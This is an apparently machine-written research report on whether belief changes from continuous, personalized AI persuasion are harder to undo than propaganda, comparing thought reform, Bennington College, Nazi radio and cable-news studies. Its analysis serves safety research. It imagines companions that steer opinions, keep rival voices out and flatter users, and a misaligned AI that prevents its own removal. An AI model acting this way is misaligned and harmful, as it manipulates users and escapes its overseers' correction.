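# Continuous personalized AI persuasion and whether its effects can be undone

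## Why an AI that keeps talking might be harder to undo than propaganda

Governments, churches, political parties and advertisers all try to change what people believe, and over the past century they have done much of this through mass media, sending everyone the same message. Since the early 2020s, many people have also talked regularly with AI systems. Some are assistants, which answer questions and carry out tasks. Others are companions, chatbots that people use for an ongoing personal relationship. Recommendation feeds don't converse, but they also adapt to each user by choosing which posts and videos that user sees.

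Any of these systems can change what its users believe, whether or not anyone intends it to. How strongly it does so is a separate question from whether users can change back afterwards, and whether they would find that harder than the followers of earlier propagandists did.

### The argument

The case for thinking that they would find it harder runs in five steps.

1. Persuasion fades. A conversation moves people, and most of the movement disappears over the following months, as Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) for human and AI persuaders alike.
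2. A persuader can hold off the fading by coming back. Further messages renew the effect, and a persuader who also listens can answer whatever doubts have come up in the meantime. "Upkeep" is the word used below for both.
3. Answering one particular person's doubts takes somebody's time, and it takes that time again for every other person. A spouse, a close friend or a priest can afford it for a few people. A propagandist with a million listeners cannot.
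4. An AI system can carry on a separate conversation with each of a million users, at a small cost per conversation.
5. So an AI could return to each person before the effect has worn off, and go on doing so for years. Fading and second thoughts, which have released people from a great many bad ideas, would no longer work in the victim's favour.

Long before AI, radio stations repeated their messages daily to millions of people, at almost no cost per listener, but announcers could not hear a listener's objections. If AI makes a difference, it is probably by answering each person's doubts.

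The fifth step seems the weakest. It assumes that the fiftieth renewal works about as well as the first and that the person keeps coming back. People might instead get bored or start to notice that the conversation always ends in the same place, and then the conclusion could fail even if steps 1 to 4 are all true.

### Where the argument comes from

Most of the argument comes from *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), a post by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Barnes started out rather sceptical, because she found the evidence for existing persuasion techniques mixed and saw no clear example of an easy way to influence people in large numbers. She also argued that manipulation was probably a danger to our ancestors too, so natural selection should have left people fairly resistant to it, and a short conversation with an untrusted stranger should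 seldom change how anyone acts.

Barnes still took AI persuasion seriously because of how much time an AI could spend with each person. She argued that persuasion today lacks personalized interaction time, and that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than any campaign does, though she conceded that data on this are hard to get. If that is right, an AI could have a large effect without being a better talker than a human, as long as it spends enough hours with people. Barnes listed romantic companions, assistants, tutors, therapists, and characters that a brand or political group might create as products that could provide those hours.

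Barnes described two of these in enough detail to check against later events. In her account, a user of the companion has an even chance of forming an emotional bond with it within months. The chatbot then influences the user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it chooses those opinions. The assistant earns trust on everyday matters where the user can see that it is right. The user then relies on it for things they can't check and lets it filter the news. Barnes argued that it is enough for people to trust the AI above other sources and return to it before the effect wears off, which is the core of step 5. Neither product has to change anyone's mind permanently in one conversation.

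She gave each of the two a 30 percent chance of becoming technically possible early enough to matter, meaning at least a year or so before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She gave a 15 percent chance to a much stronger kind of persuasion that wins people's trust even after they are warned that the AI may be lying. She called these figures "very made-up". She also thought the whole danger was perhaps ten times smaller than that from AI systems that pursue aims their developers never intended.

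Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, gave more of the reasoning behind step 4. Human persuaders tire and lose patience, while an AI can keep a conversation going for as long as the other person likes. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise more may not see them for months, but an AI can check in as often as works best and adjust its wording based on all the other patients it has dealt with. Burtell and Woodside also imagined a virtual partner that asks the user what they thought of a televised debate, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates. An ordinary propagandist can't tailor explanations to each listener, but they expected AI systems to quickly produce elaborate stories that explain away whatever doesn't fit a false belief, including events in the believer's own life.

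The same paper gives reasons why AI might persuade less well than people do. An AI has no body or face to inspire trust and no first-hand experience, and many people distrust new technology, especially when they distrust the company behind it. Burtell and Woodside left open whether people conform to a chatbot in private as they conform to the people around them. If people don't, the hours they spend with an AI might influence them less than the same hours with a friend, because much of the influence of a spouse or friends may rest on conformity.

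In 2023, Replika, a popular companion app, still had no long-term memory, so it could not easily address doubts a user had raised in earlier conversations. That limit has since weakened. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes companions that build up a persistent history with a single user, though it also notes a lack of rigorous long-term studies of AI companionship.

This can happen without a propagandist. Barnes expected that developers who train assistants on simple customer feedback would get systems that tell people what they want to hear. On a contested topic, such an assistant would earn the best ratings by arguing well for the user's view and presenting a weak version of the other side. This tendency to agree and flatter, usually called sycophancy, maintains whatever the user already believes, wherever the belief came from. Some people might also seek out this reinforcement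 on purpose. One of Barnes's scenarios includes a virtual preacher whom believers consult to stay firm in their faith.

### Three ways a belief can resist undoing

"Hard to undo" can mean three things, with different consequences. The division below is new to this report, although older work contains parts of it.

The persuader keeps renewing the belief. For example, a man decides to give up drinking because his sister has talked him into it, and she phones him every evening. When he wonders whether one beer would hurt, she has an answer, and he sticks to his decision. Then she takes a job on a ship with no telephone, and within a month or two he is much less sure.

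A persuader can change someone's mind while saying little, if it keeps them from hearing other views. Suppose a woman's new boyfriend thinks her old friends are a bad influence, and he finds a reason to cancel whenever they invite her to dinner. She comes to share his opinion of them, mainly because she no longer hears their side. An AI assistant that summarizes the news could do the same by leaving things out. One commenter on Barnes's post expected more harm from cheap AI censorship and better-targeted propaganda than from charming chatbots.

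**Changed surroundings.** The persuasion leads the person to new friends, sources or habits, which then sustain the belief. A colleague talks a woman into attending his church. By the time he moves abroad two years later, she sings in the choir and her closest friends are members, so she keeps believing without any further effort from him.

Sociologists had described all three well before companion apps existed. In *The Social Construction of Reality*, Berger and Luckmann (1966) argued that people maintain their sense of what is real mainly through conversation, which has to be continual and consistent. A Catholic who lives for years among people of another faith may go on praying and calling himself a Catholic, but without contact with other Catholics his faith stops feeling real to him. They wrote that "to have a conversion experience is nothing much"; it is harder to keep taking the experience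 seriously, and converts need a community that treats the new belief as obvious. They added that converts have to stay away from the people they used to live among, especially early on, because old friends are likely to challenge the new belief.

Two details of their account complicate the argument about AI. First, changed surroundings, as they describe them, are a form of upkeep by other people, such as the choir that keeps talking after the colleague has left. The two cases differ in who does the talking, and switching off an AI silences only one speaker. Second, they thought that vague doubts become more real once a person discusses them, so an AI that invites its user to voice every doubt in order to answer it might strengthen some of the doubts it was supposed to remove.

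*Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) summarizes a related psychological model from half a century earlier, which separates three processes of social influence: compliance, identification and internalization. Kelman used it to try to specify when influence produces superficial, temporary changes and when the changes last and become part of a person's beliefs and values. His model sorts influence by how a person comes to accept it, while the division above sorts beliefs by what sustains them later, because that determines what happens to them when the persuader goes away.

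### While the AI talks, and after it stops

Someone could try to undo a belief that an AI has planted in a user while the AI is still talking to that user every day, or after the conversations have ended. They might end because the user quits, the company withdraws the product, or a government shuts it down. The residual effect is whatever persuasion remains after that.

| What holds the belief up | Undoing it while the AI still talks | What to expect once the AI is silent |
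|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | Hard: the AI can answer a friend's argument the same evening | The belief fades, as it does when nobody renews it |
| Keeping rival voices out | Hard: the friend's argument never arrives, or arrives distorted | The belief weakens as other voices return |
| Changed surroundings | Hard, and the AI contributes little to the difficulty | Little recovery: friends, sources and habits still support the belief |

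The middle column is much the same in every row. A researcher who studies people only while they are using an AI, and sees their new beliefs hold firm for months, cannot tell which of the three is at work or whether the change is permanent. To find out, researchers have to remove the AI and then measure beliefs more than once, because a large residual effect on the first day without it is compatible with almost complete recovery by the sixth month.

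Real cases will mix the three. A companion AI that has kept a user's friends away for two years may have ended those friendships, and silencing it will not restore them. Keeping rival voices out has then also changed the user's surroundings by leaving them lonely. The length of the upkeep matters too, since a new circle of friends has far more time to form over several years than over a week. Even if the AI's talk has no permanent effect by itself, it may sustain a belief long enough for the user's life to change permanently around it.

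People may also be unable to stop the AI from talking. A user can delete an app, but a misaligned AI that ran most people's assistants and feeds might be able to prevent its own removal. Recovery would then depend on how well people can undo persuasion while the AI is still talking to them. Barnes's best hope for such conditions was that truthful assistants or filters could protect people who had adopted them before persuasive systems became common. She feared that past some point, whoever controlled the persuasive systems could take over any attempt to certify an AI as truthful.

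### Measuring agreement, and why loyalty is more

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from surveys. Suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 people into two equal groups. One group gets a leaflet in favour of a new tram line, and the other, the control group, gets a leaflet about something else. The control group shows what people would have thought without the persuasion. If 46 percent of the first group then support the tram and 40 percent of the control group do, the persuasion effect is the difference, 6 percentage points (pp). The relative increase in support is 15 percent, because 6 is 15 percent of 40. When people answer on a scale from 0 to 100, researchers often call one point a percentage point too.

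Other studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a 5-point shift is 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 58 percent of it.

To measure how much of the effect lasts, the researchers have to question both groups again, because opinion about trams may have shifted across the whole town in the meantime. If the gap between the groups has shrunk from 6 percentage points to 2 after three months, retention is one third.

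However, a person can tell an interviewer that he supports the tram without giving anything up. Loyalty is a lasting readiness to side with someone or something and to act for it. Under the working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty, a loyal person is disposed to persist in an attachment even where the commitment may require sacrifice. A man who gives money to the tram campaign and falls out with his brother over it has shown much more loyalty than one who ticks "agree" on a survey. Burtell and Woodside borrow a similar distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who in 1953 separated opinions, the answers people usually give to a question, from attitudes, their inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. Researchers now commonly use "attitude" for the survey answer as well, which obscures this distinction.

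Barnes distinguished beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they merely profess, often to show which group they belong to. Professed beliefs are probably easier to change, and changing them matters less. But she did not think the two were entirely separate, since the more people profess a belief, the more likely it is that a few of them will take it seriously and act on it. She also saw a practical obstacle for would-be persuaders. It is easy to ask people what they think straight after a conversation but hard to find out whether it changed their conduct months later, so developers can train an AI to win agreement much more easily than loyalty. Regular use of AI companions would make data on later conduct easier to collect.

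A survey effect that fades within weeks is weak evidence for or against a user's loyalty to the AI. The fading may show that the persuasion was shallow. But an AI can renew its persuasion only with people who return, and it could gain a user's loyalty while leaving most of their survey answers unchanged.

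## Prisoners under Chinese thought reform and students at Bennington College

Western civilians in Chinese prisons in the early 1950s shared cells with the people who were trying to change their minds, so they could not get away from them. Those cellmates are probably the nearest human precedent for a persuader who is always there. China expelled the Westerners when it released them, and they went home to countries where few people shared the beliefs the prison had tried to teach.

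Students at Bennington College in Vermont in the 1930s lived in much more pleasant conditions than the prisoners. They spent up to four years on a campus where most of the people they admired were further left than their parents, and many of the students moved left too. Afterwards they chose their own husbands and friends. Researchers questioned people from both groups years later, so we can roughly compare which effects remained after the persuasion stopped.

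### Life in the cell

Thought reform was the Chinese Communist Party's programme for ridding people of the ideas of the old society. Most Americans knew it as "brainwashing", a word that the journalist Edward Hunter introduced. The party aimed it mainly at China's own population, in universities, offices and peasant organizations. It also arrested Westerners, usually on flimsy charges of spying, and put them through a prison version of the programme.

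Two books reconstruct what happened to the prisoners. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, drew on interviews he conducted as a psychiatrist in Hong Kong, often within days of a prisoner's release. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, interviewed Americans who had been home for three to five years and also used memoirs and government documents. The books are not fully independent, since Schein and colleagues checked their ideas with Lifton where they could.

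In the better-run prisons, a judge told the new arrival that his guilt was not in doubt and that the government was lenient with anyone who confessed sincerely, but did not tell him what he was supposed to have done. The prisoner then joined a cell of Chinese inmates who had already made acceptable confessions. Their own progress depended on getting him to make one, so they accused him and shouted at him day and night, and sometimes beat him. If he invented a crime to please them, they usually rejected it as insincere.

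In the quieter parts of the process, the prisoner wrote his autobiography repeatedly and kept a diary. In study sessions, the cell read Communist texts, and each man had to apply them to his own conduct. The men could explain why the conclusions were right but could not dispute them. Because several cellmates were listening, at least one was likely to notice when a man dodged the point. Even taking up too much room while asleep counted as showing a selfish attitude. The authorities let in only Communist newspapers, and they either withheld a prisoner's letters or passed on the ones with bad news.

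All this isolated prisoners from the outside world while giving them almost no time alone. Schein and colleagues contrast it with the Soviet practice of solitary confinement, which they report some inmates found a relief after the group cell. They also describe a prison in Shanghai that put strangers in pairs and forbade them to speak. The pairs talked anyway, often discovered that they both hated the authorities, and resisted better afterwards. Cellmates strengthened the persuasion only when they agreed with it, which suggests that one sceptical friend could do a lot to protect someone who talks to a persuasive AI every day.

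Thought reform also shows how much labour this kind of upkeep takes when people do it. Cells held from two to more than twenty inmates, several of whom might spend months trying to reform one foreigner. The authorities could sustain this because the other prisoners did the work, with their own release at stake.

### Unfreezing, changing and refreezing

To explain why some prisoners changed, Schein and colleagues adapted a model by the psychologist Kurt Lewin that treats a belief as a balance between pressures. In their example, a man believes that a person must always put himself first. His father's example and his own past successes push him towards the belief, while guilt about hurting others and a wish for affection push him away from it. He can usually explain away small changes on either side, so a persuader has to upset the whole balance. Schein and colleagues divide this process into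 three stages.

1. In *unfreezing*, the persuader weakens whatever supports the old belief until the person wants to change. Prisoners lost contact with everyone who knew them as a doctor or a priest, and heard from everybody around them that they were criminals. Hunger, lack of sleep and chains wore them down as well, although the authors thought that these mattered less than the attack on a prisoner's picture of himself.
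2. In *changing*, the person finds a new belief to adopt. A prisoner often began to identify with one particular cellmate, perhaps a man who had done the same job before his arrest. He started to take that man's judgments seriously and then to apply them to his own past.
3. In *refreezing*, the new belief settles in. It has to fit the rest of the person's character, and people who matter to him have to approve of it. If neither happens, he changes again once the pressure is off.

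The prison controlled the first two stages almost completely. It could also provide approving companions for the third stage, but only until the prisoner's release.

One prisoner's account shows how far the second stage could go. He had resisted for two years and felt no guilt about anything. Then, after a personal crisis, he thought back to a morning in 1948 when he and a companion left a friend's house and found a man outside the gate who had starved to death. He now realized that he had mainly felt annoyed at having his day spoiled. He came to accept that he had been selfish all his life, and eventually that he had been guilty of espionage. Years later he told his interviewers that the struggle with his own faults "goes on even today". His concern with his faults lasted without anyone visiting him to reinforce it, perhaps because it rested on something he really had felt and was ashamed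 of by his own standards.

### How much survived release

Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners, 13 of them missionaries, who had spent between one and five years in prison. Many arrived in Hong Kong badly confused. Five days after crossing the border, a French doctor asked whether Lifton was on the side of the people or of the imperialists. Measuring attitudes that week would have made thought reform look fairly powerful.

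Three or four years later Lifton visited many of them again in Europe and America. He counted one of the 25 as a truly successful convert, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, and knew of only one or two more among the scores of other prisoners he had heard about. Most of the others had become harsher critics of Communism than they were before their arrest. But they still felt some of the fear and guilt from prison, and several were still disputing the accusation that they had served Western imperialism. Many also said the ordeal had made them more sensitive to other people.

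Father Simon seems to have maintained his beliefs after returning home by shutting out opposing views, as his jailers had done in prison. Lifton thought he had narrowed his outlook and was constantly protecting himself from anything that might upset his single-mindedness.

Schein and colleagues interviewed 15 people and sorted the outcomes by type. Some prisoners had confessed to nothing or had resisted almost entirely. Others had signed confessions they knew to be false, and often came home hating the Communists for forcing them to sign. A small number praised their captors and repeated Communist slogans when they arrived home, but decided within a few weeks to a year that the prison had forced these views on them. Another very small group still showed the change when they were interviewed.

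People in that last group had new standards for judging themselves. They worried that buying a house was self-indulgent, and they had dropped old friends who now seemed frivolous. Even so, Schein and colleagues found no one who had switched basic loyalty to the Communists, despite years of constant personal persuasion. These Americans cared more about the underdog and about the Chinese people, and criticized American society more sharply, but they had not attached themselves to political groups.

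According to Schein and colleagues, the new attitudes lasted in people who found others at home to share or support them. Where the attitudes did not last, part of the explanation may be that some prisoners had been less persuaded than they seemed. One former prisoner said he used to prepare answers hours in advance in case his cellmates asked what he was thinking. If a man like him dropped his Communist opinions in Hong Kong, he had only stopped pretending. Nobody can now say how much of the apparent fading happened this way.

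### The soldiers who stayed

The Chinese army also tried to indoctrinate American prisoners during the Korean War, using milder methods on much larger groups. The web page *pow mia* reproduces American figures from 1998: 7,140 Americans captured and interned, 4,418 returned, and 21 who refused repatriation. By subtraction, the other 2,701 died in captivity. About one in 210 survivors refused to return.

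In 1953 Schein, then an Army psychologist, interviewed some of the returning soldiers. He concluded that the Chinese had controlled the prisoners effectively but had not been very effective at indoctrinating them. They had broken up friendships and chains of command, and got a good deal of collaboration from men who mostly had not changed their political views. Anyone who used the prisoners' propaganda broadcasts to estimate the number of converts would have greatly overestimated it.

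Refusing to go home meant giving up family and country, but it does not prove conversion. A man who had informed on fellow prisoners, for example, might have refused more out of fear of an American court than attraction to China. The 21 went to live in China, where the political surroundings supported their choice, but many later left. A photo caption in Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War* reports that all but two had returned home by the 1960s, although the wording could refer to all 21 men or only to the five in the picture. The men may have returned because their beliefs had changed, or because they were homesick or life in China was hard. In either case, whatever loyalty they felt in 1953 was usually not strong enough to keep them there.

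### Bennington

Bennington was a small women's college that had opened in 1932. Its students came mostly from well-off, conservative families, and most of its teachers supported President Roosevelt's New Deal. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who taught there, surveyed the students between 1935 and 1939 and published the results in *Personality and Social Change* (1943).

Before the 1936 presidential election, Newcomb found that 62 percent of first-year students at Bennington favoured the Republican candidate, Alf Landon, which was close to the figure for their parents. Only 15 percent of third- and fourth-year students did. The younger and older students were different women, so the gap alone does not show that anyone changed her mind, but Newcomb also questioned many of the same students repeatedly and found that their views shifted in the same direction. At Williams and Skidmore,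 which he used for comparison, older and younger students differed much less.

Unlike the prisoners, students at Bennington did not have to confess to anything. Newcomb explained their shift toward liberal views by the standing that went with those views on campus. The women their fellow students chose as most worthy of representing the college were also among the least conservative, so a newcomer who wanted to belong had a reason to listen to them. Some students stayed conservative, never fully "unfreezing" in the term used for the prisoners, because they cared more about their family's approval or kept to a few friends who thought as they did.

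In the early 1960s Newcomb went back to women who had been Bennington students in the late 1930s. *Persistence and Change* (Newcomb, Koenig, Flacks and colleagues, 1967) reports that about 60 percent had preferred Kennedy to Nixon in 1960, roughly twice the share the researchers expected among women of similar wealth, education and region. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) reports another survey from 1984, when the women were in their late sixties or older. Around three quarters preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan, compared with about a quarter of women of similar age and education.

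The comparison groups are too different to calculate how much of the effect lasted. In 1936 the older students were compared with first-year students at the same college, while in 1960 and 1984 the graduates were compared with women who had never attended it. But the gap was very large after almost fifty years. An effect that was only fading slowly should not leave a gap that large, so something was probably renewing it.

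Newcomb thought the women's liberal views lasted because of the company they kept. They had mostly married men from their own social class who were more liberal than was usual for that class, and they had made friends with similar views. Women who married conservatives were more likely to drift back towards their parents' politics. A liberal husband can continue the campus's influence for decades after four years of college, without the college's involvement. This is the clearest example so far of changed surroundings.

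### Why the two groups ended up so differently

The obvious difference between the two groups is that the prisoners returned to families, churches and newspapers that contradicted what they had learned in the cell, while the students built lives among people who agreed with what they had learned on campus. The length of the persuasion cannot be the main reason the students' new views lasted longer, since the prisoners had between one and five years of it and the students up to four. The prisoners were also under far more pressure.

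There are at least four other explanations, though, and some of them are quite good.

- **Coercion.** A person who remembers the chains has an easy way to dismiss everything that he said while wearing them. Force also gave the prisoners a grievance, which may be why so many ended up more hostile to Communism than before. An AI that people talk to by choice would be closer to Bennington in this respect, and its effects might last longer for that reason alone.
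- **Age.** Lifton's Westerners were mostly between 35 and 50. The Bennington women were around 20, and Alwin and colleagues argued that political attitudes are most open to change in early adulthood and then become stable. Schein and colleagues had a similar impression of their prisoners: those aged 25 to 35 changed most, while the very old seemed least likely to confess or change.
- **What the belief demanded.** A prisoner had to accept that he was a spy and that his country was the enemy. A student had to like a president who won 46 of the 48 states in 1936. A belief of that kind is easy to keep in America whoever one marries.
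- **Who chose the friends.** A woman who was still firmly liberal at 22 would have been more likely to marry a liberal. Then her husband's politics would partly be a sign of how deep the change already was, and he would get credit for preserving something that might have lasted without him.

Comparisons within each group partly address the first three explanations. The prisoners had all been coerced, but the change lasted among those who found support at home. Among the students, who had not been coerced, those who married conservatives were more likely to drift back. So coercion cannot be the whole explanation, and the same reasoning applies, a bit less neatly, to age and to the content of the belief. The comparisons do not rule out the fourth explanation, because a convinced ex-prisoner would also look harder for sympathetic company, and no researcher assigned friends or husbands at random.

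My best guess is that surroundings matter most, but these cases can't support more than a guess, partly because of who the researchers were able to interview. Schein and colleagues deliberately looked for people who had experienced thought reform at its most intense, and warned that their 15 subjects were not a representative sample. Lifton saw only Westerners whom China had released and who were willing to talk to an American psychiatrist, so we can't treat his one convert in 25 as the method's success rate.

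Lifton also interviewed 15 Chinese people, 12 of whom had gone through thought reform at ordinary universities or special "revolutionary" ones. All 15 had left for Hong Kong, and he described them as thought reform failures. Most Chinese intellectuals stayed on the mainland, where the campaigns continued and where their friends and colleagues had gone through the same thing. They would be the most useful group for judging continuous persuasion, but neither book could include them. Their experience might have been much more like that of the Bennington students than that of the Westerners who returned home.

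## Radio, television and party agitators

Several cellmates in a Chinese prison could spend months reforming one foreigner. Radio and television reach millions of people without that labour. Researchers have also measured the effects of broadcasts much better than anyone could measure those of thought reform, because they could compare people who received a broadcast with similar people who did not. Those measurements are the best available comparison for AI persuasion.

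Two dictatorships also sent party workers to talk to people at work and at their front doors. These propagandists followed up with individuals, but did it badly.

### German radio before and after January 1933

The political content of German radio changed twice in about four years. Until 1929, stations broadcast music, lectures and weather reports and avoided party politics. Then the government began to use radio against a referendum that the Nazis and other nationalists had organized. From then on, stations carried more and more pro-government political news and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. On 30 January 1933, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, which put the stations under Hitler's control. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before, but he did so 16 times in the next five weeks.

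Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these switches to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote. Because they could not know who had listened, they calculated the signal strength in each of about 950 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. Then they compared the growth of the Nazi vote in districts with good and bad reception.

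Transmitters stood near big cities, where people voted differently anyway, so the researchers adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, occupations, religion and each district's vote in 1924, before most people could get radio. The most reassuring check is that reception had no significant relation to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical.

Radio slowed the Nazis' rise while the Weimar government controlled the stations. Between 1928 and 1930, the Nazi vote share grew by 1.8 percentage points less where the predicted share of households with a radio subscription was 8.2 points (one standard deviation) higher. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2. By the March 1933 election, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, the effect had reversed, and a similar difference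 in subscriptions was associated with a gain about one point larger. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 41.0 percent in that election instead of 43.9.

"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" concludes that one month of Nazi radio undid the effect of four years of pro-government radio. Nazi speakers may have talked listeners out of what they had heard before, or the earlier effect may have depended on constant renewal and faded once the government's speakers left the air. Both changes happened at the same time, so their effects on the election results can't be separated.

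The broadcasts against the Nazis seem to have worked better than the broadcasts for them. Assuming four voters for each radio subscription, Adena and colleagues calculate that radio persuaded 36.8 percent of its audience not to vote for extremist parties in 1930, and 9.8 percent to vote for the Nazis in 1933. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, since people who are talked out of it can stay at home.

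Voting takes very little effort, so it is only weak evidence of loyalty, while joining a party takes more. In 1932 radio reception had no significant relation to the number of people joining the Nazi party, but from February to May 1933 more people joined where reception was good. Adena and colleagues attribute to radio 58 percent of the new members in the first two months of Nazi control. Some of these people were probably converts. But party membership also helped people's careers in the spring of 1933, and those with a radio may have realized sooner that the Nazis had won.

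### The same broadcast in different towns

Over the following years the Nazis had a monopoly on German radio and prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations. Even so, the effect of their anti-Semitic broadcasts depended heavily on where people heard them.

Adena and colleagues looked at deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and at anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger went with 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. To test whether earlier attitudes mattered, they used pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–1350 as a sign of how hostile each town had been to Jews before the Nazis. Radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times larger in cities with such a pogrom than in the average city. In cities where Jews had lived at that time without a pogrom,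 a stronger signal instead went with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters.

Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners in those cities recognized the broadcasts as false and thought worse of the regime for them. A medieval massacre is a very indirect measure of what people believed in 1937, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. But using the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party as the measure gives similar results, with larger effects where that party had won more of the vote.

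Radio could not avoid this kind of backfire, because the same programme went out to both friendly and unfriendly towns. A persuader who hears a listener scoff at one claim can drop it and try another. That might make backfire rarer, but an AI that changes its story to suit each listener also risks two of them comparing what it told them and noticing the differences.

### How fast campaign advertising fades

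The German data come from elections held months or years apart, so they cannot show how long a broadcast's effect lasts. Measuring that requires persuasion that stops at a known time and surveys taken soon afterwards.

Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) report in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* that Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let them deploy about $2 million of television and radio advertising as an experiment in January 2006. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, describes the design. In 18 of Texas's 20 media markets (areas whose residents receive the same local stations), the researchers randomly chose when the advertisements would start and how much television time Perry would get. Interviewers phoned a fresh sample of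 voters every day and did not mention the advertising.

In weeks when the television advertisements ran, Perry's standing against his rivals was 4.73 percentage points higher on average. Their effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero. J-PAL puts the cost at less than five dollars per voter persuaded, which is cheap only if the election is held that week.

The television advertisement gave viewers little to remember. It made no argument and showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about his pride in Texas. The lack of argument may not explain why the effect faded, though, because the radio version listed more of the governor's achievements and had no significant effect.

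Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, measured how fast the effect of campaign advertising fades. They matched records of advertising in each media market with surveys from the 2000 presidential race and from the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. In the presidential race, half of the effect was gone after about four days. At that rate, about 30 percent would remain after a week and 9 percent after two. In the lower-level races, the advertisements moved people more at first, but half of the effect was gone within one to two days, and they found no lasting effect.

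A constant half-life doesn't describe the presidential race completely, though. With a four-day half-life and equal advertising every week, about 70 percent of the effect still present on Election Day should come from the final week's ads. Hill and colleagues found that only about half did, and the rest came from the previous five weeks. So a small part of the persuasion must have faded much more slowly than the rest.

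Hill and colleagues' explanation is that people form opinions in two ways. When asked about a candidate, most voters put together an answer from whatever they remember, so an advertisement affects that answer only while they remember it. Other voters judge each message as it arrives and update their overall opinion, which can last after they have forgotten the message. Lasting change would then come mostly from people who had thought about what they heard. An internet experiment they cite fits this account. Three weeks after people read strong arguments about urban growth, most of the effect had gone, except among the small number who most enjoy thinking hard.

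Newspaper opinion pieces require more attention than campaign advertisements, and their effects last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two randomized experiments that tested five opinion pieces. Readers' views shifted by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the shift lasted at least a month. The rapid fading in Texas is therefore typical of advertising and may not hold for every kind of mass persuasion. A conversation is arguably closer to an opinion piece than to an advertisement, because people have to reply.

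According to Hill and colleagues, laboratory researchers have also often made opinion change last by repeating the message, reminding people that it came from a credible source, having them write out their reactions, or telling them that their peers found it convincing. These methods were so heavy-handed that their success mainly showed how hard lasting change is to achieve in ordinary life. They would seem much less strange in a chat with an AI assistant, where the user writes out reactions anyway and the assistant can bring a subject up again the next week.

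### What repetition can do

Hill and colleagues argue that a steady flow of communication can sustain even short-lived effects for as long as it continues, and they give wartime propaganda as an example.

A simple calculation shows how much the frequency matters. Suppose that every message adds the same amount, *e*, to a person's support for a candidate, and that a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next message. Right after each message, support will eventually level off at

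*e* / (1 − *r*).

With a half-life of four days, 84 percent of the effect survives from one day to the next, so a person who hears one message a day levels off at about six times the effect of a single message. With one message a week, only 30 percent survives between messages (*r* = 0.30), and the level is about 1.4 times. Once the messages stop, the effect halves in four days for both people, so in this model daily contact makes the effect much larger but no more durable.

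The model probably overestimates the effect of repeated persuasion, because later messages may not work as well as the first. The case for AI upkeep has the same weakness. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate over repeated exposures. However, the model also leaves out changes in people's surroundings, which would make the effect fade more slowly once the messages stop.

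### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

American cable news is about as close as television comes to constantly reinforcing its viewers' beliefs. *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) tested what happens when regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News watch its more liberal competitor CNN for a month.

The researchers described their method in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. They invited these households to take paid surveys, asked who would be willing to watch CNN for money, and randomly chose the group that would be paid to watch from those who said yes. This group received $15 an hour, but only for correct answers to quizzes about the programmes. Its members answered an average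 of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly, so most of them really were watching.

Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the experiment had 763 participants, 304 of them in the paid group. The participants were mostly strong conservatives, averaged 54 years old, and had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week from 31 August to 25 September 2020. The researchers did not tell anyone to give up Fox, and the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction mentions participants who recorded Fox to watch later, so the experiment interrupted Fox's influence but did not remove it.

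Three days after the payments ended, the paid group differed from the control group in several ways:

- They were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more supportive of voting by mail.
- They thought Covid-19 was more important than the harm done by racial protests, which Fox had covered heavily.
- They rated Donald Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale for how warmly people feel about someone.
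- They were more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, by 0.20 standard deviations.

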